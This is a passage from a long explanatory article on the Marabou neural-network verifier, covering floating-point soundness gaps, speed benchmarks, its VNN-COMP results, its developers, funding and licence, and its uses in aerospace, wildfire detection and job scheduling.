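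A network with one ReLU shows the effect. The input x lies in [0, 1]. The hidden node adds 16,777,216 to x, the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, and the output node subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic the output equals x, so a verifier can prove that it never falls more than 0.25 below the input. But single-precision numbers have no value between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. If the deployed network uses single precision, the sum at the hidden node is rounded down to 16,777,216 for every permitted input, and the output is always 0. At x = 1 the output is 1 below the input, so the network violates the property even though the proof is correct.

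Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but an attacker could choose them deliberately. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs, architectures or weights unless it accounts for floating-point arithmetic. It recommends that verifiers model the arithmetic of the deployed program, or that engineers use quantized networks, which avoid the problem by calculating with whole numbers. Marabou can verify some quantized networks using its Round and Clip constraints, but it cannot yet produce proofs for either constraint.

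## How much faster has Marabou become, and how does it rank?

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances from four applications. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a one-hour limit, and version 2.0 used no outside solver. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

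The early version handles only ReLU and max constraints and already has symbolic bound tightening, so it resembles the program of 2019.

### Gains in each application

The paper's appendix lists the individual runs, and the results differ widely between applications.

| Application | Instances | Solved by the early version | Solved by version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loops in a robot's navigation | 260 | 234 | 260 |
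| Traffic signs seen through haze | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks | 235 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Explanations of a digit classifier's answers | 100 | just over 80 | nearly all |

The largest gains were on the traffic-sign queries. Version 2.0 was more than six times as fast on every one, and these queries account for 146 of the 263 tenfold speed-ups. The time for one query fell from 2,526.8 seconds to 7.7 seconds.

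Among the instances that both versions could solve, the speedup was smallest for the digit classifier, where version 2.0 usually finished two to three times as fast. Each of these instances involves producing a complete explanation of one of the classifier's answers, which takes many calls to Marabou.

Almost all the UNSAT robot queries became faster, and one went from 1,036.7 seconds to 55.7. Many SAT robot queries that had taken minutes now take less than a second, but one slowed from 0.2 seconds to 25.5 and another from 23.7 to 308.8. A better method nearly always shortens an UNSAT proof, but on some SAT queries the older procedure happened to reach a counterexample sooner.

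Most of the activation-pattern queries were too hard for both versions. About 187 of them, a quarter of the whole test, ran for an hour in both versions, so they don't show which is faster. On at least seven others, the early version found a counterexample and version 2.0 did not. In the most extreme case, the early version took 15.6 seconds.

The ratio of the two memory medians is misleading because they come from different applications. The 57 MB median is typical of version 2.0 on the activation patterns, and the 604 MB median is typical of the early version on the easier traffic-sign queries. Within a single application, memory use fell to about a twentieth on the activation patterns and roughly a fifth on the harder robot queries. On the digit classifier, it rose slightly, from about 502 MB to 528 MB in most runs.

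### What the speed test can show

The developers chose the instances from published uses of Marabou, and had to leave out anything that the early version could not run. The test is therefore good evidence that people who already used Marabou for such tasks gained a lot from the new version, but weaker evidence about other networks. The totals also depend on the mix of applications. With half as many traffic-sign queries, for example, there would have been about 73 fewer tenfold speed-ups.

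The test also doesn't measure Marabou's speed-up over Reluplex. The 2019 evaluation compared the two, but on different queries and with four cores, so multiplying the two results would be meaningless.

The ACAS Xu networks allow a rough comparison. Reluplex took an average of almost an hour and a half for each combination of network and property that it settled. In the 2021 verification competition, Marabou settled 183 of 186 combinations, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. However, the competition's CPU machine had 48 virtual processors, so 116 seconds can amount to an hour and a half of processor time, and Marabou also used Gurobi. These figures alone therefore do not show how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

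Comparing Marabou with other verifiers requires a test in which other teams run their own tools. The main one is VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition.

### How VNN-COMP awards points

A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, give the points for each query:

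- 10 for a correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT
- −100 for a wrong answer
- 2 extra for the fastest tool and 1 extra for the second fastest

A tool scores nothing for a time-out, and a wrong answer cancels the points from ten correct ones. The organisers then convert each tool's points on a benchmark into a percentage of the best tool's points, and add up the percentages across benchmarks. If the best tool has 800 points on a benchmark and another has 600, they receive 100 and 75.

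This makes every benchmark count equally, however many queries it contains. It also means a tool's rank depends heavily on how many benchmarks it can enter. In 2022, a tool that entered five of the twelve scored benchmarks could score at most 500 of the 1,200 possible points.

The organisers also subtract each tool's start-up time, because in practice a user would start the program once and then check many properties. In 2021, Marabou had the shortest start-up time, 0.2 seconds, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, needed 6.1 seconds. The correction therefore helps tools that must prepare a GPU first.

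### Marabou's results by year

| Year | Benchmarks entered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | Did not take part |
| 2021 | 7 of 8 scored | 5th of 12 |
| 2022 | 5 of 12 scored | 7th of 11 |
| 2023 | 10 | 2nd of 7, and first among CPU-only tools |
| 2024 | 11 | Entered the same code as in 2023 |
| 2025 | – | No confirmed entry |
| 2026 | None | Not among the thirteen tools |

The first contest, in 2020, was a friendly one with no winner, and the teams ran their tools on their own hardware.

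### 2021: strong on aircraft networks, wrong on pooling layers

Marabou scored 339.0 points in 2021, its first year in VNN-COMP, and α,β-CROWN scored 779.7. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) give the results for each benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. The table compares Marabou with the top-scoring tool on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Solved by Marabou | Solved by the top tool | Marabou's score |
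|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 185 | 94.7 |
| Digits, fully connected networks | 54 | 70 | 69.9 |
| Photographs, residual networks | 39 | 58 | 62.6 |
| Photographs, proposed by the Marabou team | 29 | 53 | 45.0 |
| Photographs, limits chosen to be difficult | 6 | 14 | 38.4 |
| Digits, ReLU and sigmoid networks | 19 | 61 | 28.4 |
| Digits, networks with pooling layers | 34 | 60 | 0 |

Marabou came third on the small aircraft networks. It was much further behind on the image networks, including those its own team had proposed. It did not enter the benchmark of very large, sparse networks for database indexing.

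Marabou's worst result was on the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values by taking their maximum or average. It earned 340 points there for 34 correct answers and lost 2,600 for 26 that the organisers counted as wrong. Its total of −2,260 counted as zero. No other tool had as many wrong answers in the whole contest.

The top tool proved 53 of the 60 properties and found violations of the other 7. Marabou agreed on those 7 but proved only 27 of the 53, so it must have wrongly reported violations of the remaining 26.

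The rules did not yet require a counterexample, so the organisers could not check such reports directly. They counted a tool's answer as wrong if it disagreed with every other tool's. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the tool that disagrees may sometimes be right, but 26 such cases in one benchmark suggest a fault in Marabou.

The errors did not affect Marabou's place. With only the 34 correct answers, it would have gained about 48 points and still been almost 200 points behind the fourth-place tool.

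### 2022: new rules and fewer benchmarks

Marabou entered fewer benchmarks when it fell to seventh place, and the competition had changed in several ways, so the lower rank does not mean that Marabou became slower.

The rules now required a valid counterexample for every SAT answer, and a tool that could not provide one received the penalty if other tools gave a different answer. A correct SAT answer earned 10 points, whereas in 2021 it earned only 1 if a simple attack could find the counterexample.

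The number of machines teams could choose from grew from two to five. Most cost about three dollars an hour, so the contest compared tools at roughly equal cost, not on identical hardware. Marabou ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while one of the GPU machines had only 8 virtual processors. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top three teams all chose GPU machines that year.

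The networks also grew, the largest from about 42 million parameters in 2021 to 138 million in 2022. In both years, teams could adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark, so the results show how well a tool performs when its own developers choose the settings. A user running the default settings on a new network may get worse results.

Brix and colleagues conclude that these changes make it hard to measure progress from year to year. Running an old tool on new benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because its team had tuned it for the old ones.

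### 2023: second place

Marabou's best year was 2023, when it solved 594 queries. α,β-CROWN, which uses GPUs, won with 721. NeuralSAT solved the most after Marabou, with 452, and the best CPU-only rival, nnenum, solved 319.

The improvement coincided with a wider choice of benchmarks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten for Marabou, including the aircraft networks, database indexing, traffic signs and vision transformers. A tool that supports more kinds of network can score on more benchmarks, so the result reflects Marabou's versatility as well as its speed.

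Wu and colleagues cite Marabou's second place as evidence that it is on par with the best verifiers. That fairly describes the ranking, but they also acknowledge a considerable gap between Marabou and the GPU-based tools, especially on larger networks. In total, Marabou solved 82% as many queries as the winner.

Marabou's answers on the vision transformers later turned out to be unsound. The organisers had no reason to penalise them at the time, so the published count of 594 answers does not correct for this. Some of those answers are therefore probably not valid proofs, and Marabou's lead over NeuralSAT was smaller than it appeared.

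The 2023 competition and the 2024 speed test also measured Marabou under different conditions. In the competition, Marabou could use many processors and an outside solver, but the speed test allowed only one core and no outside solver. A user who installs Marabou with pip and runs it on a laptop has a setup closer to the speed test.

### 2024 to 2026

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists eleven benchmarks for Marabou. The vision transformers are no longer among them, and the additions include a text-robustness benchmark and two sets of image classifiers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Because the team entered its 2023 code again, the 2024 contest did not test any later improvements.

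That was Marabou's last confirmed entry. Haoze Wu, first author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, also co-wrote the next report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), so at least one developer stayed involved with the contest.

Marabou was likely absent in 2026 partly because a competitive entry requires so much work. Brix and colleagues noticed in 2022 that many teams registered but never submitted a tool, perhaps because supporting so many kinds of benchmark takes considerable effort. Marabou would also have competed without the GPU support that its developers had planned.

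## Who built Marabou, who paid for it and who maintains it?

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Kyle Julian are the only people who co-wrote the 2017 Reluplex paper and both Marabou papers, from 2019 and 2024. The rest of the team changed almost completely over that period.

### From Stanford to six institutions

Katz finished a doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 2015 and spent 2016 and 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher in Barrett's group at Stanford. Barrett specialises in automated reasoning. Stanford University's *Clark Barrett* profile lists Marabou next to the SMT solver cvc5 and Pono, a program that checks hardware and software designs. Katz and Barrett wrote the Reluplex paper with Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and David Dill.

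Katz joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018, so Marabou had two bases by the time its first paper came out in 2019. That paper has thirteen authors, eight of whom had not worked on the Reluplex paper: Derek Huang, Duligur Ibeling, Christopher Lazarus, Rachel Lim, Parth Shah, Shantanu Thakoor, Haoze Wu and Aleksandar Zeljić. Of these eight, only Wu and Zeljić also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Katz was the corresponding author for the first paper and Wu for the 2024 one.

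The 2024 paper has seventeen authors from six institutions:

| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Stanford University | Haoze Wu, Aleksandar Zeljić, Teruhiro Tagomori, Kyle Julian, Pei Huang, Min Wu, Clark Barrett |
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Omri Isac, Idan Refaeli, Guy Amir, Shahaf Bassan, Ori Lahav, Guy Katz |
| Heriot-Watt University, Edinburgh | Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya |
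| University of Strathclyde, Glasgow | Wen Kokke |
| East China Normal University, Shanghai | Min Zhang |
| NRI Secure, a security company with an office in Palo Alto | Teruhiro Tagomori (also at Stanford) |

The order of names on the research papers gives a rough idea of who led what. Haoze Wu was first author of the papers on parallel solving (2020) and DeepSoI (2022), so the current search procedure was largely developed at Stanford. Isac, in Jerusalem, led the work on proofs, and Zhang co-wrote the first paper about it. Several other authors seem to have come to the project through its applications. For example, Amir led a study of robot navigation, Bassan one on explaining networks' answers, and Lahav one on removing unnecessary neurons.

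The three authors in Scotland develop Vehicle, a language for stating and proving properties of programs that contain neural networks. Wu and colleagues write that Vehicle uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised tools. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* page lists Marabou as supported and tools such as auto_LiRPA as under consideration, so the Vehicle team has its own reason to keep Marabou working.

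Wu, the most active Stanford developer, has since left the university. Wu completed a doctorate under Barrett in 2024, is now an assistant professor at Amherst College in Massachusetts, and is also affiliated with the chip company Broadcom and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Isac, whose doctoral adviser is Katz, was still at the Hebrew University in July 2026.

### Where the code lives

Katz and colleagues published the Reluplex code in 2017 under Katz's personal GitHub account. The first version of Marabou appeared there too. The project later moved to a shared GitHub organisation called NeuralNetworkVerification, probably by February 2021, because the Python package released that month had the organisation's name in its title.

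Katz's copy is still online, but its README refers readers to the shared repository for the latest version. A shared organisation can have several administrators, so the project no longer depends on one person's account.

### The licence

Marabou has used the modified BSD licence since 2019. It allows anyone to study, change and redistribute the program, including as part of a commercial product with secret source code. The licence text, Marabou's *COPYING* file, sets three conditions:

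- Copies of the source code must keep the copyright notice and the licence text.
- Compiled copies must include the same text in their documentation or other materials.
- Nobody may use the names of the copyright holders or contributors to advertise a derived product without written permission.

Marabou's authors, its contributors and their institutions share the copyright. If the current developers stopped working on it, another group could continue from the existing code without asking permission.

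The licence also excludes all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, as is normal for free software. A manufacturer that relies on an UNSAT answer from Marabou therefore has no guarantee from the developers that the answer is correct, and has to make that case itself.

The two libraries that Marabou links to by default, Boost and OpenBLAS, have similarly permissive licences, unlike the optional Gurobi.

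### Tests and rules for contributors

A mistake in a verifier can produce a false proof, so developers need to know quickly when a change breaks something. The later *Marabou* README describes four kinds of test:

| Test | What it checks | When it runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One small component | Every build |
| System | A complete use of the solver, with access to its internal parts | Every build |
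| Python | The Maraboupy interface | Every pull request |
| Regression | A complete query, from its files to its answer | Every pull request, but only levels 0 and 1 |

A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before adding it to the main code. GitHub runs the tests on its own servers.

A unit test might check that a ReLU whose input is at most 5 gets an output limit of 5. A regression test consists of a network, usually a property, and the expected answer. Queries A and B from the first section would be suitable regression tests, with SAT expected for A and UNSAT for B. If a faulty change to the bound-tightening code limited x to 0.4 in query A, Marabou would report UNSAT and the test would fail.

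The developers sort regression tests by running time into levels 0 to 5. They have long written in the README that they will run the higher levels weekly or monthly "in the future". Until they do, the automatic checks can miss a fault that appears only in a long search. The README describes regression tests only for networks in NNet or MPS files (MPS is an old text format for linear programs), although ONNX is now the main network format.

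Marabou has few formal rules for contributors. They install pre-commit, which formats their C++ code each time they commit a change. New unit tests go in a folder beside the code they check, and each needs an entry in the build files. The README contains no mention of a steering committee or an agreement for contributors to sign. The project credits people in two files, AUTHORS and THANKS.

### Who paid

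The papers and READMEs name more funders over time. The table lists each one where it first appears:

| Source | New funders |
|---|---|
| Reluplex paper, 2017 | Intel |
| First Marabou paper, 2019 | DARPA (the US military's research agency), the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Israel Science Foundation, the US–Israel Binational Science Foundation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Ford, Siemens, and CURIS, Stanford's programme for undergraduate research |
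| README after the 2019 paper | General Electric and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a research consortium of the chip industry |
| Marabou 2.0 paper, 2024 | The European Research Council (ERC), Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI |
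| Later README | IBM |

The project's later README still lists most of the early funders, some of which renewed their support. For instance, it gives three grant numbers from the Binational Science Foundation and two from the Israel Science Foundation. It does not list the British and Chinese funders, which appear only in the 2024 paper.

That paper also shows which group each grant supported. The NSF, Ford and the two Stanford centres helped pay for the work at Stanford. The Israel Science Foundation and the ERC supported the Jerusalem group, the EPSRC supported the three authors in Scotland, and the NSFC supported Zhang's work in Shanghai. One grant (number 2020250) from the Binational Science Foundation, which funds joint American and Israeli research, appears under both Stanford and Jerusalem.

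The ERC money came through a project called VeriDeL. In 2023, Katz won an ERC Starting Grant, which is for early-career researchers.

None of these lists gives amounts, so it is unclear from them which funder contributed most. Nearly all the support with a grant number comes from research funders, which usually judge results by publications. This may be one reason new methods have often appeared in papers and separate research versions, while the packaged program had no new release between April 2024 and November 2025. The README calls Marabou "a research product".

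### Company money and company use

Intel, Ford, Siemens, General Electric and IBM have all supported the project, but this does not show that any of them checks its own products with Marabou. A company may fund university research to follow a field or to meet students it could hire. Intel was slightly more involved in 2017, when Kuper worked with the team, but that work was also research.

The FAA supported the project, and one of its staff, Neal Suchy, commented on the Reluplex paper. Neither fact means that the agency has approved Marabou or would accept its proofs when certifying an aircraft.

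The licence also lets any company use Marabou without funding it or telling the developers, so evidence of industrial use has to come from case studies. In both READMEs, the developers make the more modest claim that several flagship projects at Stanford's AI safety centre use Marabou.

### How many people do the work

In June 2024, two months after version 2.0.0 came out, Ecosyste.ms counted 1,094 commits (saved changes to the code) to Marabou by 46 people. The GitHub repository had 238 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and 86 forks, or personal copies.

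Contributors averaged about 24 commits each, but the distribution was very uneven. Ecosyste.ms also calculates a "development distribution score", which is 1 minus the most active person's share of the commits. Marabou's score was 0.503, so one person had made 49.7% of all commits, or about 544. The other 45 had made about 12 each on average.

Pull requests show a similar concentration. In autumn 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NeuralNetworkVerification / Marabou issue stats* counted 176 of them:

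| Account | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| wu-haoze (Haoze Wu) | 42 |
| dependabot (a program that proposes library updates) | 40 |
| MatthewDaggitt | 30 |
| anwu1219 | 17 |
| OmriIsacHUJI and omriisack (Omri Isac) | 11 |
| wenkokke | 7 |
| AleksandarZeljic | 7 |
| Ten other accounts | 22 |

Without the automatic updates, 136 remain, and three accounts opened 89 (65%) of them. Katz opened only three, so in recent years he has mostly led research and supervised students. The count may be incomplete for the early years, since it includes only 17 human accounts but 46 people had committed code.

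Daggitt ranked near the top although neither Stanford nor the Hebrew University employed him. He had also opened 23 issues (bug reports, questions or requests), more than anyone else. In total, 73 accounts had opened 157 issues. People with no formal role in the repository opened 93 of the issues but only 5 of the pull requests, so insiders had to fix nearly all the reported problems.

In the year around the release of version 2.0, the project received 104 of its 176 pull requests, 30 of them automatic, and 72 of its 157 issues. Issues opened in that year took 21 days on average to close, compared with ten months over the project's whole history. The difference is partly an artefact, because the average excludes issues that are still open, and an issue less than a year old cannot have taken more than a year to close. Even so, the developers were answering many questions within weeks.

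Going by these figures, the project depends heavily on two or three people at any one time. The Python package had a single registered maintainer in June 2024, so even publishing a new release depended on one person. Wu's move to Amherst adds to the risk. Of the selected papers on Wu's website, the two from 2026 are about database queries and tuning, not neural networks.

On the other hand, the project has already survived large changes of staff. Twelve of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors were not on the 2019 paper, and between the two papers Marabou gained a new search procedure and the ability to produce proofs. Two established professors, Barrett and Katz, can bring in new students, and recent extensions such as the clause-learning verifier PICID show that research on the code continues. Routine upkeep, such as supporting new versions of Python, is less secure because it rarely leads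 to a paper.

Marabou's academic audience is much larger than its group of developers. The Hebrew University's research database lists 439 citations in Scopus, an index of academic literature, for *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* and 30 for the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues. Some of the citing papers only mention Marabou or compare another tool with it, so the citation counts don't show how many people use it.

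### How newcomers learn the tool

The README is the best starting point. It explains installation and the main options. The repository includes sample networks and properties, so a new user can run an aircraft query with one command. A folder of Python examples covers Maraboupy, and an interactive notebook explains how to choose settings for split-and-conquer mode.

The project's website, Neural Network Verification, is out of date. Its home page still describes Marabou as a tool for fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, though Marabou also supports convolutions, sigmoids and much else. The newest heading on the *Publications* page is 2020, so the page doesn't list the papers on DeepSoI, proofs or version 2.0.

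Isac gave the most recent introductory tutorial in July 2026, at a workshop on logical methods for neural network analysis. The first part covers the theory, from the definition of a query to the search tree and ways to prune it. In the second, participants run Marabou on an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file and try different options. The third introduces the main Python objects, from variables and equations to activation functions, and ends with exercises.

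The slides give installation steps only for Linux, and the exercises are in a repository under Isac's own account, not the shared one. The official Python documentation is out of date and some calls on the slides don't match the packaged release, so a newcomer who gets an error should check the example programs in the repository.

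## Who uses Marabou, and for what?

Most published uses of Marabou come from universities, but several involve companies that build aircraft, satellites or sensors. In the most detailed company study, from 2023, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to check a neural network that steers an aircraft around other traffic. Liu and Cofer work for the avionics company Collins Aerospace. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the network as Boeing's.

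### A collision-avoidance network from Boeing

Engineers can compare the ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table they imitate, but Boeing's network has no such table. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error in a simulator. The training penalised the network for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to the original route. Engineers had also tried the network in a controlled flight test with two general-aviation aeroplanes.

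The network is small, with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each and one output. The inputs describe the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the controlled aircraft's position relative to its route. The output sets the rate of turn, up to 3 degrees per second left or right.

The output passes through tanh, which the team's version of Marabou did not support, so the team removed the function and converted limits on the turn rate into limits on the value that enters tanh. The conversion is exact because tanh always increases, so each output corresponds to exactly one input. For example, a limit of 1.5 degrees per second, half the maximum, becomes a limit of about 0.549. Three of the inputs also depend on one another through a sine, which is not linear, so the team fixed one angle in each query to remove it. Each answer therefore applies only to that angle.

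The main property was that the aircraft should stay at least 2,000 metres apart. No algorithm can settle such questions for every system that combines a neural network with non-linear motion. Liu and co-authors therefore examined only the moment when the distance is exactly 2,000 metres, and asked whether the network could choose a turn that makes it shrink. If both aircraft fly at speed v, the distance changes at the rate

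v cos(β − ψ) − v cos(β − τ)

where β is the direction of the other aircraft, ψ is its heading relative to the controlled aircraft, and τ is the controlled aircraft's turn over the next second. All three are angles, positive to the right. Cosine falls steadily between 0 and 180 degrees, so if both angles in brackets lie in that range, the distance shrinks exactly when τ is greater than ψ. This condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it.

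Suppose the other aircraft is directly to the right and its heading is 1 degree further left, so ψ = −1 and the paths converge. The controlled aircraft must turn left by at least 1 degree in the next second. If the network chooses a gentler left turn, straight flight or a right turn, the two aircraft get closer. The team considered only values of ψ between −3 and 3 degrees, because outside this range the aircraft cannot turn fast enough for the network's choice to matter.

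Marabou found a violation for every direction β that the team tried between 0 and 180 degrees. Liu and co-authors thought the simulated encounters had rarely reached these situations, leaving the network with too little training on them. The result does not show that a normal flight would ever reach them. Showing that would require tracing the aircraft's path from its starting point, which the team suggested as a next step.

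The other tests also went badly. At one of five chosen inputs, a change of 0.02 in the scaled values could change a strong left turn to a right turn, so sensor noise might make the aircraft swing back and forth. The team described six encounters with an obvious correct response, such as a head-on approach or an aircraft overtaking from behind, and the network behaved as expected in only one. According to Cofer, the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

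These findings concern the network alone. Cofer's diagram of the collision-avoidance demonstration also includes a backup planner and a monitor from Collins that predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects one of the two plans. Liu and co-authors proposed using the counterexamples for retraining, either as examples with known correct answers or as starting positions in the simulator.

Cofer also explains why an avionics company would want such an analysis. Certification normally relies on tests that exercise all of a program's code, partly to expose unintended behaviour. But a few tests can run all of a neural network's code and reveal little about what the network does. Cofer expected that small networks with a few numerical inputs could qualify for critical functions first, while large image networks would not yet meet the requirements. Cofer listed Marabou, α,β-CROWN, NNV and VeriNet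 as tools that could supply evidence for certification.

### Wildfire detection at Elbit Systems

VeriFIRE is a joint project of the Hebrew University and the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. It concerns an airborne system that uses infrared sensors to look for new wildfires. One network picks out suspicious areas in the images, and another classifies each area as fire or not fire.

When deciding what to verify, Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022, *veriFIRE*) found that Elbit's potential customers had little interest in robustness to small arbitrary changes, the property that most verifiers target. The customers wanted assurance that if the system detects a weak fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. Amir and colleagues called this local consistency. For a background image b and a fire signal t, the system's input is b + αt, and the network's score must never fall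 as the intensity α rises.

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) reported the first results in *veriFIRE*. They tested the network that makes the final decision. It takes two 25-by-25-pixel images as input, one from before the suspected fire and one current. It has about 92,000 parameters in three convolutional layers with max pooling and two fully connected layers.

To turn the intensity property into an ordinary query, they put an extra layer in front of the network. This layer takes a number s, multiplies the fire signal by it and adds the background. The verifier then searches over one number between 1 and 2 instead of 1,250 pixel values.

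The query compares each score only with the score at s = 1, so it is weaker than the 2022 definition. A network with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 at s = 1, 1.5 and 2 could pass, even though its score drops from s = 1.5 to s = 2. Comparing every pair of intensities would take two copies of the network.

The other property concerns blur. A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and each sensor spreads its light over neighbouring pixels slightly differently. The detector's score should stay above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of position within the pixel, amount of blur and intensity. The sensor manufacturer's blur function was too complicated for current verifiers, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector.

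| | Fire intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to search over | 1 | 4 |
| Property proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 4 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Hardware for each query | One CPU | One GPU |

Each query covers one background image. The blur outcomes add up to 2,011, but Refaeli and colleagues also give the number of blur queries as 1,698.

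The intensity property failed for 44% of the images. A failure does not necessarily mean a missed fire, because a score can drop below its starting value and still exceed the alarm threshold. The blur proofs apply only to the imitation of the blur function. The imitation's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise on test samples, but the team has not yet verified it for all inputs.

All these experiments used α,β-CROWN, not Marabou. Three of the authors, Amir, Katz and Refaeli, are Marabou developers, and Isac lists the project among Marabou's applications. The queries are ONNX and VNN-LIB files, so other verifiers could read them, but the blur queries ran on GPUs, which Marabou cannot use.

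Refaeli and colleagues write that the networks already run in the operational system, but they also describe it as a system Elbit is considering for its aircraft. Verification is not yet part of Elbit's standard development process. The team uses the counterexamples to find out which backgrounds cause failures and to choose new training data. Many industrial networks are larger than this one, so the method would have to scale further.

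### Satellites and spacecraft

Thales, a French aerospace and defence company, has used Marabou in work with researchers at KTH in Stockholm, without any of Marabou's developers taking part. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes how they checked part of a program that looks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The program estimates the friction in a wheel, summarises its changes in two histograms and passes each histogram to a separate small neural network. One network recognises faults of type C and the other type D, each with three levels of urgency.

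Both networks have a single hidden layer of ten ReLUs. The team chose Marabou because it can always settle queries about networks this small and has a convenient Python interface.

Longuet and colleagues knew of no verifier that could handle the code that computes the histograms. They therefore added noise to a recording ten times, computed the ten histograms and noted the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then searched all histograms within these limits for a misclassified one, with one query for each of the three wrong classes. For one recording of a C fault at the lowest urgency, noise of 0.5% produced limits that contained a histogram classified as the next level.

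This method does not prove that the whole program is robust. Ten samples can miss a histogram that the noise could produce, so a proof may not cover every real case. The limits also include histograms that no recording would produce, so a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Taking 100 samples instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2%, which suggests the approximation is reasonable.

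The networks were more robust to uniform noise than to other random noise of similar strength. Scaling the signal by more than 2% strongly affected the classification. The effect was much smaller when the team considered only whether the network detected a fault, not the urgency.

Longuet and colleagues also proved results that do not depend on any one recording. A histogram always gets the highest urgency for fault C when its bars stay under certain heights and Σ i·hᵢ lies between 2.56 and 4.29, where hᵢ is the height of bar i. Every correctly classified histogram of that class in their data met these conditions. They found similar conditions for the lowest urgency and for the absence of a C fault, but none for the middle level or for any class of D.

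GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have worked with Marabou's developers on a simulated docking problem. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied a network that controls the thrusters of a spacecraft approaching another one. They wanted to prove that the spacecraft eventually arrives.

Mandal and colleagues looked for a number of steps, k, after which the spacecraft has either moved closer to its target or slowed down by at least some fixed amount. Its speed cannot fall forever, so it must eventually get closer. They measured distance and speed using sums of absolute values, which Marabou can represent exactly, instead of the usual square roots.

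An earlier controller, with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, failed this test. In many regions, Marabou found counterexamples for every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. The team trained a new controller with 20 nodes per layer, ReLUs in place of tanh and a reward that favoured a direct approach.

The team had divided the positions and speeds into 71 regions, and Marabou, with Gurobi's MILP search, then proved the property in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest.

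This proof shows that the spacecraft eventually starts to approach, but not that it keeps getting closer. The team left that for later. A related method gave a more complete guarantee. It trains a second network that assigns a number to every position and speed, and Marabou checks how that number changes. For example, the number might start at 5 or less, never go below 0, be at least 6 in every unsafe state, and fall by at least 0.1 per step until the spacecraft arrives. The spacecraft can then never become unsafe, and it must arrive within about 50 steps.

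Collins has also continued to work on verification. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* deals with sensor readings that depend on one another. Checking every combination of values in the sensors' ranges includes cases that never occur, so Liu instead uses the smallest convex region that contains the training data. If two readings always rise together from 0 to 1, for example, this region excludes the case in which one is 0 and the other is 1. The paper does not name a particular verifier.

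No published account of these projects mentions a regulator accepting a proof from Marabou, or a product entering service because of one. This is partly because the rules are unfinished. In 2025, Longuet and colleagues described the joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation as still in preparation.

### A job scheduler that users might try to cheat

Research groups have used Marabou for a wider range of questions. For example, Wu and colleagues describe checking whether Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster, is strategy-proof. This means that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs.

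Decima is a graph neural network. A job consists of stages that depend on one another, and the network calculates a summary of each stage from the stage's own data and the summaries of connected stages. Suppose a simple network of this kind has the rule

h3 = ReLU(0.5r3 + 0.2(h1 + h2))

where r3 is the resource requirement of stage 3, and h1 and h2 are the summaries of two stages connected to it. In another job, stage 3 may be connected only to stage 1, and the rule becomes h3 = ReLU(0.5r3 + 0.2h1). The weights stay the same, but the equations change with the job.

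This is why such a network is hard to save as an ONNX file. But once the jobs are known, the calculation is an ordinary feed-forward network, which the researchers entered in Marabou by hand. Marabou recovered the network's layers, and the connections that skip layers, from the equations.

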